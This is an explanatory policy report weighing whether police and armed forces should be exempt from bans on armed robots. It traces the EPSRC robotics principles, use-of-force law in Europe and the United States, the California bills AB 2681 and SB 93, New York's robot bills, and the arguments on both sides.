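# Should police and armed forces be exempt from rules that stop robots harming people?

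## What an exemption for police and armed forces would exempt them from

The Principles of Robotics are five rules for people who design, build and use robots. Experts from engineering, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences drafted them in September 2010 at a retreat organised by two British research councils. One of the councils, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), put them online in 2011. The first rule says that designers should not make robots solely or primarily to kill or harm people, "except in the interests of national security". *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) also gives a plainer version for the general public, which rules out robots as weapons except for national security reasons.

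Many other rules work the same way. Legislators and robot manufacturers have forbidden people to arm robots, or to use them to injure, threaten or restrain anyone, and have then exempted the police, the armed forces or the national security agencies. In this report, a harm limit is any such rule, design feature or contract term, and state security forces are the exempted bodies, together with border agencies and contractors. An armed robot is a ground robot or drone that carries anything meant to injure, from explosives to pepper spray. Whether an exemption is a good idea depends partly on how much other law still applies to the exempted force. A good deal of other law still applies to police, and more than applies to an army at war.

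### How national security got into the first rule

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist and one of the drafters, describes the exception as a compromise in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016). She writes that the research council feared the British public might reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. Most of the drafters had pacifist leanings and would have been happy with a flat rule against robots as tools for killing, but armies already used robots as weapons. The drafters came to think that opening with a principle everyone knew to be false would reduce the whole document's influence, and that a rule nobody can enforce may be worse than none. Bryson adds that practical policy had to allow for the government's interest in security and industry; in 2014 the United Kingdom was the world's sixth largest arms dealer.

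A reader of *Revisiting Asimov* (Winfield, 2011) objected almost immediately that "national security" could mean anything. Alan Winfield, a roboticist who also helped draft the principles, replied that the phrase was the part "I'm least happy with" and called it a pragmatic compromise. He said the exception might persuade roboticists who worked on military machines to accept the rest of the principles, which they would otherwise have rejected entirely.

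The exception was already in the three rules that the technology lawyer Lilian Edwards wrote on the back of an envelope during the retreat and posted that week, under the pen name Pangloss (2010), in *Edwards' Three Laws for Roboticists*. The debate that Winfield remembers was therefore probably about whether to keep it. Edwards had written only "kill", but the final text has "kill or harm", which also covers tear gas, electric shocks and other less-lethal force. The group also removed a phrase that would have let owners build "self defence" into a robot, such as taser shocks against thieves. Boden and colleagues note that this went further than existing law.

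Boden and colleagues drafted their rules with Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics in mind, which first appeared in a 1942 short story. The first law says a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The second says it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first, and the third says it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. Boden and colleagues rejected these as real rules because no robot can know all the ways a person might come to harm, because Asimov's own plots rely on loopholes in the laws, and above all because the laws address the machine, when in their view only people can be subject to a law. So they turned the ban on harming people into a rule about what people design, the duty to obey into a duty on designers and operators to comply with existing law, and self-protection into product safety.

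Exemptions are easier to write into a rule for roboticists than into a rule for robots. Asimov's first law has no exception for soldiers or police, and could hardly have one, because the robot owes its duty to every human being. Roboticists work for particular customers, and a rule for them can easily make exceptions for some of those customers.

The EPSRC rule makes an exception for national security but mentions neither police nor soldiers, so it is unclear whom it exempts. A counter-terrorism squad could invoke national security about as easily as a regiment. The official commentary condemns killing people with guns "outside warfare", which suggests that the exception covers only armies. Bryson read it that way in a 2023 note, accepting lethal robots in war but not in policing, because a robot has no self to defend. The philosopher Vincent Müller was less sure. In *Legal vs. ethical obligations*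 (2017), he pointed out that the exception allows robotic weapons for "state agents", and that European law already reserves weapons of war to the state. He argued that if the drafters meant only such weapons, they had restated the law and should have said so, but if they also meant to keep armed robots from the police, they had gone beyond both the law and generally accepted ethics.

A review workshop in 2016 did not resolve this either. Its organisers asked for comment on whether "critical exceptions", such as national security weapons, limited the practical use of the principles. Prescott and Szollosy (2017), in *Ethical principles of robotics*, report a unanimous conclusion that the principles should be amended through a thorough and inclusive process, but that conclusion concerned the document in general, not this clause.

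The first rule has another gap, which would remain even if the exception were removed. It covers what a robot is designed for but not how people later use it. The rule's authors conceded that a creative person could use almost any robot for violence. In 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman with explosives on a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot. The rule would not have applied to that robot because it was not designed as a weapon.

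### Where harm limits sit and how forces get round them

A rule against robots harming people can take any of four forms. The EPSRC rule is a design principle, which is advice to engineers. Its drafters did not intend it as a hard-and-fast law, although British Standard BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots, has since incorporated it.

Product-safety law has more force. It binds whoever makes or sells the machine and covers how the machine behaves in its intended use. For example, the maker of a care robot might have to prove by testing that the robot's arm stops before it crushes a hand. The law on conduct binds the person who does the harm, whatever tool they use, so an assault with a drone is still an assault. This law gives police officers extra powers and places extra limits on them. Finally, a manufacturer can limit the robot with software that cuts the motors on contact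 with a person, or limit its use with a contract in which the buyer promises never to mount a weapon on it.

An exemption normally applies only to the layer of rules it was written for. If a legislature bans armed robots but exempts the police, an officer who injures someone with one must still justify the injury under the law on police conduct. Even when the law allows an officer to use force, the robot's software may block it, or a contract the department signed may forbid it.

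Exemptions also come in different forms.

| Form | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope exclusion | Puts a use or user outside a law altogether, so that none of its duties apply | The European Union's AI Act leaves out AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes |
| Conditional exception | Permits what the law otherwise forbids, for listed purposes and with listed safeguards | The same Act bans police from live biometric identification (picking people out as they pass, usually by face) in public places, but allows it for purposes such as a search for a kidnapping victim, subject to authorisation |
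| Waiver | Lets a named official lift a rule in a particular case | Under a 2023 US Defense Department directive, the deputy secretary could waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon for urgent military need |
| Silence | Leaves a force to its general powers, because nobody wrote a rule | A police manual on force covers pistols and batons and contains nothing on robots |

A conditional exception lists purposes that a court or a journalist can later use to check what the police did. A waiver leaves a signed record that the rule was set aside, while a scope exclusion means that none of that law applies. The EPSRC exception comes closest to a scope exclusion, since it names a purpose and attaches no safeguard to it. A lack of rules can have the same result without anyone having decided on it, and such gaps are common in the United States. *Regulating Police Robots*, by Isaacs, Friedman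 and Heydari, describes the current regulation of these machines there as "anemic".

### Who steers the robot

It also matters whether a person was directing the robot when it did harm. Isaacs and colleagues, who surveyed American police robots in 2023, set out a scale of operator control. The scale starts with remote control, in which an operator directs each movement from a distance. Some remote-controlled robots help a little by braking before an obstacle or closing a gripper around an object. Under supervisory control, the operator sends the robot to a place, watches it make its own way there and takes over if necessary. At the far end, the operator only sets a goal, such as patrolling a car park for a night, and the robot carries it out with nobody watching. In this report, an autonomous robot is one that senses its surroundings, and selects and carries out at least some physical actions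 without a person directing each one.

Police use both remote-controlled and autonomous robots, for different jobs. Bomb-disposal robots are largely remote-controlled, as are the drones that police in Chula Vista, California, launch from a rooftop towards emergency calls. Operators in a control room fly these drones, and had sent them to more than 16,000 calls by 2023. The best-known autonomous police robots are patrol machines such as the Knightscope K5, a wheeled robot with cameras and thermal sensors. New York's police announced in 2023 that they would use one in Times Square and its subway station. Some drones can also fly pre-set patrol routes.

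The police robots in that survey had autonomy only in movement and observation. Police have rarely used robots to apply force, and in most recorded cases a person steered the robot and gave the command. A harm limit that covers only autonomous weapons would therefore miss most of the force police have used through robots.

The scale describes tasks better than machines, because the same robot may run under remote control in the morning and patrol alone at night. A law that sorted robots by model would therefore work poorly. The law on conduct needs little adjustment for remote control, because an officer made a decision that a court can examine. When a robot acts autonomously, the decision was made by whoever set its goal, perhaps hours earlier and without any particular person in mind.

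### The law on police force

The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990) are the common international starting point. They are not a treaty, but the European Court of Human Rights expects national rules on police firearms to take account of such international standards. Three of their requirements recur nearly everywhere.

Necessity means that officers must try non-violent means first, as far as possible, and may use force only where other means fail or have no prospect of working. Proportionality means that the force must fit the seriousness of the offence and the aim of the operation. The imminent threat requirement applies to firearms. Officers may fire at a person to defend themselves or others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and in a few related cases, such as when arresting someone who poses that danger and resists. Intentional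 killing is lawful only when "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". Governments may not use a public emergency to justify departing from any of these rules.

The same document gives some support to people who want police to have armed robots. It calls on governments to develop non-lethal incapacitating weapons and protective equipment, so that officers have less need for deadly force, and to evaluate such weapons carefully and control their use.

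In Europe these ideas are binding under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life. It permits a death only when it results from force "no more than absolutely necessary" for one of three purposes: to defend someone from unlawful violence, to make a lawful arrest or prevent an escape from lawful detention, or to quell a riot or insurrection. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 2 of the Convention* (2025) explains that this test of necessity is stricter than the one the Convention applies to limits on free speech, for example, and that the force must be strictly proportionate to the purpose. An officer who makes an honest mistake for good reasons does not breach the article. The court also declines to second-guess someone who had to react in the heat of the moment, but it examines how commanders planned and controlled the operation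 and whether they kept the risk to life as low as they could.

A robot operator behind a wall, with a video feed and a negotiator on the telephone, has a weaker claim to the allowance made for decisions in the heat of the moment. Most uses of an armed robot will count as planned, because somebody has to fetch the robot, load it and drive it into position.

Article 2 also requires a state to have a legal framework that defines when its officers may use force and firearms. In *Alkhatib and Others v. Greece* (2024), the judges faulted Greece for lacking an adequate framework for potentially lethal force in maritime surveillance, after the coast guard had shot a passenger on a migrant boat. A European government that let its police arm robots without any rules would risk the same finding.

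American law sets a similar limit through the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable seizures. In 1974 a Memphis officer shot Edward Garner, a fifteen-year-old burglary suspect, as he climbed a fence to get away. The officer was reasonably sure that the boy had no weapon. State law allowed "all the necessary means" to make an arrest. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), a US Supreme Court majority held that police may use deadly force against a fleeing suspect only if nothing less will stop the escape and the officer has probable cause to think the suspect poses a significant threat to the life or physical safety of "the officer or others". European judges take much the same view of suspects who threaten nobody.

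Four years later, in *Graham v. Connor*, the US Supreme Court extended a single standard, "objective reasonableness", to every claim of excessive force in a stop or arrest, deadly or not. Judges weigh the severity of the crime, any immediate threat to officers or others, and whether the suspect resists or flees. They take the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene and allow for split-second decisions. *Part II*, by instructors at the Federal Law Enforcement Training Centers (FLETC), explains that the officer's choice need only fall within the range of reasonableness, even if hindsight shows another option was better. This standard is looser than the European test of absolute necessity, so an armed robot could pass the American test and fail the European one on the same facts.

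The latest change widened the period that courts must examine. Near Houston in 2016, an officer stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls, jumped onto the doorsill as the car began to move, and fired two seconds later. The lower courts considered only those two seconds, when the officer was plainly in danger. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach and ruled that a court must consider everything relevant that led up to the shot. It did not decide whether it counts against officers if they created the danger themselves. If police used a robot, a court would also consider the decision to send it and what they had tried before.

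None of these tests exempts a remote operator, but all of them were developed for officers who were physically present. Isaacs and colleagues observe that American policies and training are based on the assumption that an officer is at the scene and may fear for his or her own safety. If the officer is elsewhere, self-defence no longer justifies force, but the defence of other people still can.

Armed conflict has different rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) distinguishes humanitarian law, which applies only during armed conflict, from human rights law, which applies at all times. Police may use force only as an exceptional measure, according to another ICRC text, while soldiers in combat use it as the ordinary means. Soldiers may attack enemy fighters because of their status, without waiting for an imminent threat or offering arrest first, unless the fighters have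 surrendered or are out of action through wounds. Proportionality in policing protects the suspect, whereas in war it protects nearby civilians, whose expected losses must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

The rules of war do not apply to soldiers merely because they are soldiers. The United Nations principles also cover military and state security forces when they exercise police powers, especially arrest and detention. European judges applied Article 2 to Turkish soldiers who shot and killed an unarmed man in the buffer zone in Cyprus, and found that the killing was not absolutely necessary.

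## The case for exempting state forces

Supporters of exemptions want rules against arming robots to bind private people but not state security forces, and they give four reasons. First, only the state may lawfully use force, so a rule against private misuse need not cover it. Second, a robot can face an armed person in an officer's place. Third, police and soldiers who hurt someone with a robot already have to answer to the law on force, which supporters think is enough. Fourth, a ban written now would forbid tools that nobody has had the chance to evaluate. Researchers could check most of the facts behind the last three reasons, but no experiment could settle the first, which is about the state's authority.

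### The state's monopoly on force

In a 1919 lecture, the sociologist Max Weber defined the state as the body that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate physical force within a territory. Private people may defend themselves, but otherwise they must mostly leave force to officials, whom the state appoints, trains and can punish. On this view, a police officer who sends an armed robot towards a gunman is using a new tool to exercise a legal power that a hobbyist who bolts a rifle to a robot does not have.

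Supporters argue that an exemption for armed robots should be read the same way as exemptions in ordinary weapons law. California, for example, makes it a felony to possess a machine gun but exempts police departments, and that exemption is not generally taken as permission for the police to shoot whomever they like.

However, a state's monopoly on force does not determine which weapons its officers may use. Governments often restrict their own officers' weapons. Since 2021, for example, California has limited the use of rubber projectiles and tear gas to break up protests, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Weapons* (2024) notes. One could even argue that the monopoly gives a state more reason to restrain its officers, because the people they use force on have no lawful way to fight back.

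Whether the argument works therefore depends on the reason for the ban. If the aim is to stop untrustworthy people from arming robots at home, a ban on private use is enough and the police can be exempt. But the worry that robots make force too easy to use, or might hurt the wrong person, applies to police robots as much as to hobbyists' robots.

### A robot in the officer's place

The argument from officer safety has had the most effect on legislation so far, because it led to the failure of a California bill, AB 2681. Assemblymember Akilah Weber (now Akilah Weber Pierson) introduced the bill in February 2024, and Boston Dynamics, which makes the four-legged robot Spot, sponsored it. The bill would have banned making, selling or operating robots fitted with weapons, including stun guns and tear gas as well as firearms. It covered both remote-controlled and autonomous robots.

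AB 2681 fully exempted the US Defense Department and contractors building robots for it, but gave police only conditional exceptions for bomb disposal, related training and testing, and destroying property when someone's life was in imminent danger. Committee staff in both houses pointed out that police could not use an armed robot for anything else. The Senate Committee on Public Safety's *Weapons* (2024) added that this would rule out a repeat of the remote-controlled killing in Dallas.

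No legislator voted against the bill at any stage, and its official analyses listed no opponents as late as 23 August 2024. The Senate amended the bill on 20 August to exempt every governmental entity, then removed the exemption three days later. That reversal prompted the California Police Chiefs Association to oppose the bill. In a statement reprinted in CalMatters' *AB 2681* (2024), the association complained that the exemption had followed months of discussions with the sponsor, yet the Senate reversed it within days. Weber Pierson felt "blindsided", according to DroneXL, a drone news site. The Assembly gave its final approval by 61 votes to none, but eighteen members did not vote, twice as many as in May. Some of them may have been absent.

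The police chiefs described a gunman who has already hurt people and barricaded himself in a building. They argued that under AB 2681, officers would have to expose themselves to gunfire to set off a flash-bang grenade that a remote-controlled machine could have delivered. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 22 September. In *AB 2681 Veto Message* (2024), he supported the aim of restricting armed robots but objected that the bill would also stop beneficial police uses, such as a remotely operated robot that uses less-lethal force to drive an armed suspect out of a barricaded position or to protect officers. In *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Prohibit Police Use of Weaponized Drones* (2024), Police Magazine said that he had repeated the police lobby's argument almost verbatim.

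The example does expose an oddity in the bill, which would have let police use a robot to blow a door open when a life was in danger, but not to put tear gas through the doorway. But a short amendment allowing remote-controlled robots to deliver less-lethal force would have fixed that. Newsom's reasons do not support arming robots with guns or explosives, or letting autonomous robots use any force.

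Some police chiefs have also argued for using robots for deadly force. After the Dallas killing, the city's police chief said that negotiations had failed and that other options would have put officers in grave danger. San Francisco's chief, whose department sought permission for such use in 2022, hoped never to need it but wanted "the option to be able to save lives".

ACLU California Action (2024), the lobbying arm of the state's civil liberties unions, called armed robots unnecessary and dangerous and accused Newsom of serving the police lobby and weapons manufacturers. It did not say how police should deal with the barricaded gunman. A more direct reply is that the police chiefs compared the robot with the wrong alternative. Officers can often fire tear gas from behind cover or from an armoured vehicle, and an unarmed robot can look around, carry a telephone to the suspect or relay an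 officer's voice. The benefit of arming the robot is any further reduction in injuries to officers, suspects and bystanders, which researchers could study by comparing similar stand-offs.

### The law that already binds police

Supporters also point out that forces exempt from a robot law must still obey other laws. In California, an officer may use deadly force, with any weapon, only when it is necessary to defend against an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The state also classes armed vehicles and aircraft as military equipment, so a police department must get approval from its city council or county board before it acquires or uses one, and the public must have a chance to comment.

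Compared with these rules, AB 2681 looks weak. A violation would have been an infraction, the lowest grade of offence, with a fine of $100 to $2,000 before surcharges. An officer who kills someone unlawfully with a robot could already go to prison, so a fine of that size would probably add little deterrence.

But the law on force mostly applies after an officer has used it, when courts judge the officer's decision. A ban on armed robots would apply earlier, when departments decide what to buy and manufacturers decide what to build. Many laws work at both stages. Traffic law, for instance, sets speed limits and also punishes drivers who injure people through carelessness.

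The approval rule answers this objection better because it applies before a purchase. Its weakness is that each city or county decides for itself. In late 2022, San Francisco's supervisors voted to let police use robots for deadly force, then reversed the decision within days after a public backlash. This could show that local control works, or that the result depends on how many people happen to be paying attention. Researchers could count how often local bodies refuse such requests and how often courts find against officers who use force from a distance.

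### Tools of unknown value

The police chiefs objected that AB 2681 would cover all drones, remote-controlled devices and "other emerging robotic technology". Their objection reflects a general argument against early bans. Police have used robots to apply force only a handful of times, so nobody knows much about how armed robots might be useful. If a legislature forbids them now, police will never gain the experience that could show the ban was a mistake.

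The drafting of AB 2681 gives this argument some support. The first version would have accidentally covered several harmless activities, and legislators later added exceptions for robot-fighting competitions, blank-firing guns used as film props and university research. They also widened the exception for defence contractors after committee staff warned that it applied only to companies that already had a contract, which could keep newcomers out of the business. Drafters who missed these cases could also have missed a useful police tool.

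However, all of those mistakes came to light within six months and the legislators corrected them. The value of armed robots and the harm they might do are both unknown, so it matters more which mistake would be easier to undo. A legislature can repeal a ban by an ordinary vote, but it would probably be harder to take armed robots away from departments that have bought them and trained people to use them.

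An exemption also produces evidence only if someone is required to collect it. A legislature that wanted to learn from police experience could pass a conditional exception that allows a trial in a few cities, requires a public report on every use and expires on a set date. A general exemption includes none of these conditions.

### SB 93 and the exemption of everyone on duty

Weber Pierson, by then a state senator, tried again in January 2025 with SB 93. By April the bill exempted any member, agent, officer or employee of a federal, state or local agency acting within the scope of the job. *Weapons* (2025), the California Legislature's 3 April version of the bill, added in a closing clause that the law would not "sanction, authorize, prohibit, or regulate" any government body's purchase or use of robots. This scope exclusion comes closer than any other California text to putting the monopoly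 argument into law.

The exemption in SB 93 went far beyond what Newsom had asked for. His veto message concerned less-lethal force from remotely operated robots, but the exemption also covered guns, explosives and autonomous robots. It applied to every public employee, including many whom the state has never authorised to use force. It also applied to private companies building armed robots for government use, although the April amendments required their staff to be able to show that they were doing so.

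The exemption led to a sharp debate about police power and racial justice at the bill's first hearing, held by the Senate Public Safety Committee on 1 April 2025, according to the Daily Journal's *'Killer robots' bill debate turns tense over exception for police* (2025). The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other critics attacked the bill for exempting the police. The committee still passed it by six votes to none.

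Strictly speaking, SB 93 would not have given police any new power, though some critics warned of a dangerous expansion. Police could already use armed robots with local approval, and the bill's closing clause left that rule in place. A stronger complaint is that once a state has declared armed robots too dangerous for everyone else, it may seem to approve of police using them if it says nothing about the police.

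The bill never reached a vote of the full Senate. The Appropriations Committee placed it on its suspense file, a list of bills held back for a decision on their cost, and on 23 May 2025 declined to release it. It formally failed on 2 February 2026. The history in LegiScan's *CA SB93* (2025) gives no reason, so it isn't evidence that the police exemption caused the failure. Another California bill, which would have bound the police, also failed within the same two years.

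### New York's bill binds the police

The version of New York's proposed Responsible Robotics Act introduced in January 2025, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2025), forbids anyone to arm a robot or drone "whether or not acting under color of law", a legal phrase that covers officials using their official powers. It also forbids anyone to use a robot to menace, criminally harass or physically restrain a person. The bill is much stricter than people suggest when they describe it, as they often do, as a ban with an exemption for police and the military. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*, for example, said that police and contractors "get a pass".

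New York's bill would give police almost the same narrow exceptions as AB 2681. The misunderstanding probably comes from those exceptions and from the bill's full exemption for Defense Department contractors. The bill would also require police to get a warrant before sending a robot anywhere an officer would need a warrant to enter, and to release information about their robots on request. People harmed by a violation could sue the agency responsible.

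| | AB 2681 (California, final version) | SB 93 (California, April 2025) | Responsible Robotics Act (New York, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Making, modifying, selling, transferring or operating an armed robot | Operating an armed robot | The same acts as AB 2681, plus menacing, harassing or restraining people with any robot |
| Police | Bound, except for bomb disposal, related training and destroying property during a deadly threat | Exempt while on duty | Bound, with similar exceptions |
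| Armed forces | Defense Department and its contractors exempt | Exempt while on duty | Contractors exempt; the department itself not mentioned |
| Penalty | Fine of $100 to $2,000 | Fine of $100 to $2,000 | Civil penalty of $25,000 to $100,000 |
| Result | Vetoed, September 2024 | Failed, February 2026 | In committee, without a vote, in January 2026 |

Of the three, only SB 93 gave the police a general exemption. All three exempted the companies that build weapons for the armed forces, and no one seems to have disputed that.

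### What robot makers gain from a ban on civilians

These bills grew out of a pledge that Boston Dynamics and five other companies made in an open letter in October 2022. Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) lists the other five as Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree Robotics. Videos of people attaching guns, grenades and flamethrowers to robots they had bought had prompted the letter. The companies promised not to arm their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or help others to do so, to check what customers planned to do with them when possible, and to explore technical features that might make arming them harder. They also called on legislators to prohibit misuse.

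The pledge made no exception for government customers, but it covered only one class of machine. According to WHYY's *Some leading robot makers are pledging not to weaponize them*, the companies did not object to the "existing technologies" that governments use to protect themselves and enforce the law. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns against autonomous weapons, pointed out that a signatory could still work with armies or police on other kinds of robots. It noted that another subsidiary of Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, was developing a walking defence robot for counter-terrorism.

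A law against civilians arming robots would help protect these companies' reputations. Boston Dynamics' chief executive gave this as a reason for the pledge, saying that people will accept robots only if they trust them. The law would also bind buyers and competitors who had made no such promise. It would cost the companies very little in sales, because hobbyists who want to arm robots are not an important market. Police departments, however, are good customers. New York's police signed a contract for Spot in 2023 that *Popular Science* put at about $750,000. An exemption for the police lets a manufacturer support a ban without antagonizing them.

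Still, self-interest does not explain everything Boston Dynamics did. It sponsored AB 2681 when the bill still covered the police, and it told Popular Science that it supports the New York bill, which would cover them too. Its terms of sale forbid every customer to arm the robot, so a police department that put a weapon on a Spot it had bought would breach the contract, even if state law exempted the police. The companies with the most to gain from an exemption are those that sell armed robots. The ACLU gives the example of Ghost Robotics, which did not sign the pledge and has built a robot dog with a rifle for the military market.

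## The case for a ban with no exemption

Opponents of exemptions want a ban on armed robots to apply to the police as well as everyone else. Some also want it to cover the armed forces, at least for robots that would choose whom to attack. Their best-known philosophical arguments concern autonomous robots, but most of the robots police have used for force were remote-controlled. Campaigners who also want to ban remote-controlled weapons need other arguments, mainly that operators may misjudge a scene from a distance and that bystanders may get hurt.

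### A robot has no self to defend

The simplest argument takes up a few lines of the note that Bryson wrote to a doctoral student in 2023. As premises and a conclusion, it goes:

1. Police may kill only in self-defence.
2. A robot has no self to defend.
3. Therefore police should not use lethal robots.

It is hard to dispute that a robot has no self to defend, since it is property and police may not kill a person just to save equipment. But officers may also use deadly force to protect other people, under both the European Convention on Human Rights and the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Tennessee v. Garner*. If a man is about to kill a hostage, a police sniper on a distant roof may shoot him, although the sniper is in no danger. The sniper's own safety plays no part in the justification, so it can't matter that a robot has no safety to protect.

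A narrower version of the argument survives. If police may use deadly force only to protect people, and a robot is not a person, then an attack on a robot never justifies killing the attacker, and police would have to show that the suspect was endangering someone else. This could matter a good deal, because an officer who meets a raised gun in a doorway may have to shoot at once, while a department that sends in a robot can let the suspect destroy it and lose only money. But the argument only limits when police may fire, so a department could respect that limit and still own armed robots.

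The argument also does not apply to less-lethal force. Police may sometimes use a stun gun to arrest a violent suspect when nobody's life is at risk, so they do not need a self-defence justification for it. The case for a complete ban needs a further premise, such as that robots or their operators would be bad at judging when force is justified.

### Machines that decide when to use force

The law on the use of force requires a police officer to decide whether someone poses an imminent threat and whether anything milder would work. The officer therefore has to judge what the person intends and what is likely to happen next. In *"Hands Up, Don't Shoot!"* (2016), Peter Asaro, a philosopher who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, accepted that engineers might build a robot that recognises raised hands, but thought they would find the subtler parts of the legal standard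 much harder to turn into software. He asked researchers in human-robot interaction to stop designing robots that use violent or lethal force on people, and to consider ethical codes and laws against such robots.

The technical part of this argument depends on what machines can do, which is far more now than in 2016. If a robot could one day judge threats more accurately than a frightened officer, the same reasoning would support using it.

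Christof Heyns, a human rights lawyer who served as the United Nations' special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in *Human Rights and the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems (AWS) During Domestic Law Enforcement* (2016) that a weapon outside meaningful human control threatens a person's dignity as well as their life. On this view, someone who may be about to die is owed a decision by another human being who has considered that particular person, so improving the machines would not remove the objection. Heyns saw even stronger reasons for concern about such weapons in policing than in war, because police have a duty to protect the public and human rights law demands a more personal judgement about each use of force than the law of war does.

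People disagree about how much dignity should matter. A panicking officer may give a suspect very little consideration before shooting, and a hostage who dies because police held back a more accurate machine has suffered something worse than a loss of dignity. Heyns's supporters can reply that a court can at least question the officer and punish a bad decision.

Heyns argued against autonomous weapons, but he wrote that machine autonomy can enhance human autonomy where a person keeps meaningful control. In those cases, he thought the law should hold the person to a higher standard of responsibility. The Dallas police chose their target and set off the explosives themselves, so his argument would not have ruled out what they did, although they would have needed a stronger justification for it.

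The roboticist Noel Sharkey, who chaired the committee that Asaro co-founded, extended the objection to the armed forces. In *Why robots should not be delegated with the decision to kill* (2017), a reply to the first EPSRC rule, he argued that national security does not justify letting a robot decide whom to kill. He doubted that such weapons could reliably tell fighters from civilians or weigh civilian losses against a military advantage, as the law of war requires, and he expected their spread to make the world less secure. Sharkey goes further than Bryson, who accepts lethal robots in war. But his objection is also to autonomy, so an army could meet it by having a person decide on every shot.

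### Why campaigners want to ban remote control too

Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) calls for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in war, policing and border control. It also recommends that other governments copy a New York City bill that would stop police from arming any robot, including those controlled by a person.

One reason for a ban to cover remote-controlled robots is that their operators may misunderstand what is happening. Eleni Manis, research director of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York campaign group, told CBS News that officers making life-or-death decisions from a distance "may not appreciate the gravity of what they're doing" (*NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots*, 2026). She also worries that they will not be fully aware of the situation (*Council bill aims to permanently disarm NYPD's robot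 dogs*, 2026).

This problem is probably more serious the farther the operator is from the scene. Under the New York City Police Department's 2026 policy on its tactical robots, a trained operator stays at the scene and keeps continuous control, and one model has a range of about 300 metres. These robots are unarmed, but someone operating an armed robot in the same way would also be close to the colleagues and witnesses who know what is going on. The robot's cameras might even show more than an officer could see by looking round a door. Manis's worry applies better to drones that police fly from a control room across the city.

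The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has opposed arming police robots since 2021. In *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*, Guariglia (2026) says the group wants a law that covers both drones and ground robots and forbids police to cause any bodily harm with them, including by pepper spray, rubber bullets, tasers or ramming. The group also says that cities should not buy armed machines and that police should not be able to use general-purpose ones to hurt people. In an earlier statement, the EFF rejected weapons on both ground robots and drones, whether a person or an AI system controls them.

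EFF wants the ban to cover less-lethal weapons partly because companies are already developing them. Campus Guardian Angel planned trials in Georgia and Florida schools for the autumn of 2026. Its remotely piloted drones are meant to distract a school shooter, crash into them and fire irritants. Axon, which makes the Taser, paused its plan for stun-gun drones in schools after a public backlash in 2022, but one of its executives was discussing such drones again in 2026, according to WSB-TV's *As AI in policing grows more powerful, Atlanta leaders debate* (2026). EFF considers San Francisco's policy too weak a model because it bars police from using robots for deadly force but not for less-lethal force.

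Guariglia also warns that a drone could make a school shooting worse. It could injure bystanders or people trying to help, and the gunman might fire at it and hit children running away behind it. The public demonstrations that EFF had seen used stationary mannequins in controlled conditions. EFF's criticism of this evidence is fair, but its own warnings are also predictions, because neither side has results from a real shooting. The risks also apply less to a ground robot carrying tear gas into a house where the suspect is alone than to a small drone in a crowded building.

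A more general reason for legislation is that manufacturers can change their minds. Wood (2021), in *A New York City Councilmember has proposed the first bill*, pointed out that Boston Dynamics' ban on arming Spot is a contract term, which the company can alter from one sale to the next. In 2021, Human Rights Watch listed the drone maker Skydio among the companies with similar restrictions. By June 2026, Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, was saying on a podcast that the company had been wrong to suggest it would stop the military from arming its drones, and he called such bans "ultimately misguided". Bry was asked about soldiers, so EFF is guessing when it infers that Skydio will let police arm its drones too. But Skydio supplies fleets of drones to American police, and in most places no law would stop a department from arming them if the company agreed.

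### Bills that would bind the police

In *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, Guariglia (2026) wrote on 30 November that many American lawmakers and residents were realising that no laws protect them from armed police drones and robots. San Francisco's policy is a partial exception. Legislators elsewhere have proposed stricter rules since 2021, with little success.

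New York City's Int. 2240 was probably the first such bill in the country. Council members Ben Kallos and Vanessa Gibson introduced it on 18 March 2021, after police took an unarmed, remote-controlled Spot robot to a crime scene in the Bronx. Kallos wanted to act before "the technology gets ahead of the laws". The bill prohibited the NYPD from authorising anyone to use, try to use or threaten to use an armed robot. It also prohibited the NYPD from authorising the use of any robot, armed or not, in a way "substantially likely to cause death or serious physical injury".

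The second prohibition would have closed a gap in the EPSRC rule, which covers only what a robot is designed for. It would have applied to the Dallas robot even if a bomb-disposal machine holding explosives did not count as an armed robot. But the bill defined a weapon as a device "designed to inflict death or serious physical injury". Makers of pepper spray and stun guns design them to avoid serious injury, so the bill would probably have allowed police to mount them on robots. Wood criticised the bill for not banning all force by robots. The council never passed it.

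Council Member Jennifer Gutiérrez introduced Int. 871, a successor to Int. 2240, on 30 April 2026. *NYC bill would ban NYPD use of armed robots in policing* (Thompson and Yancey-Bragg, 2026) reports that she calls it the Asimov Act and described it as a ban on the NYPD "using robots against our communities". intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 871* (2026) summarises its two prohibitions, which closely follow those of the earlier bill. The main change is that police could not use a robot in a way substantially likely to cause "physical injury", whether serious or not. That would prohibit a good deal of less-lethal force. However, the bill does not apply to drones, which are the machines companies now propose to arm. It is in the council's Committee on Public Safety, and intro.nyc's *Jennifer Gutiérrez* page lists six sponsors from the 51-member council.

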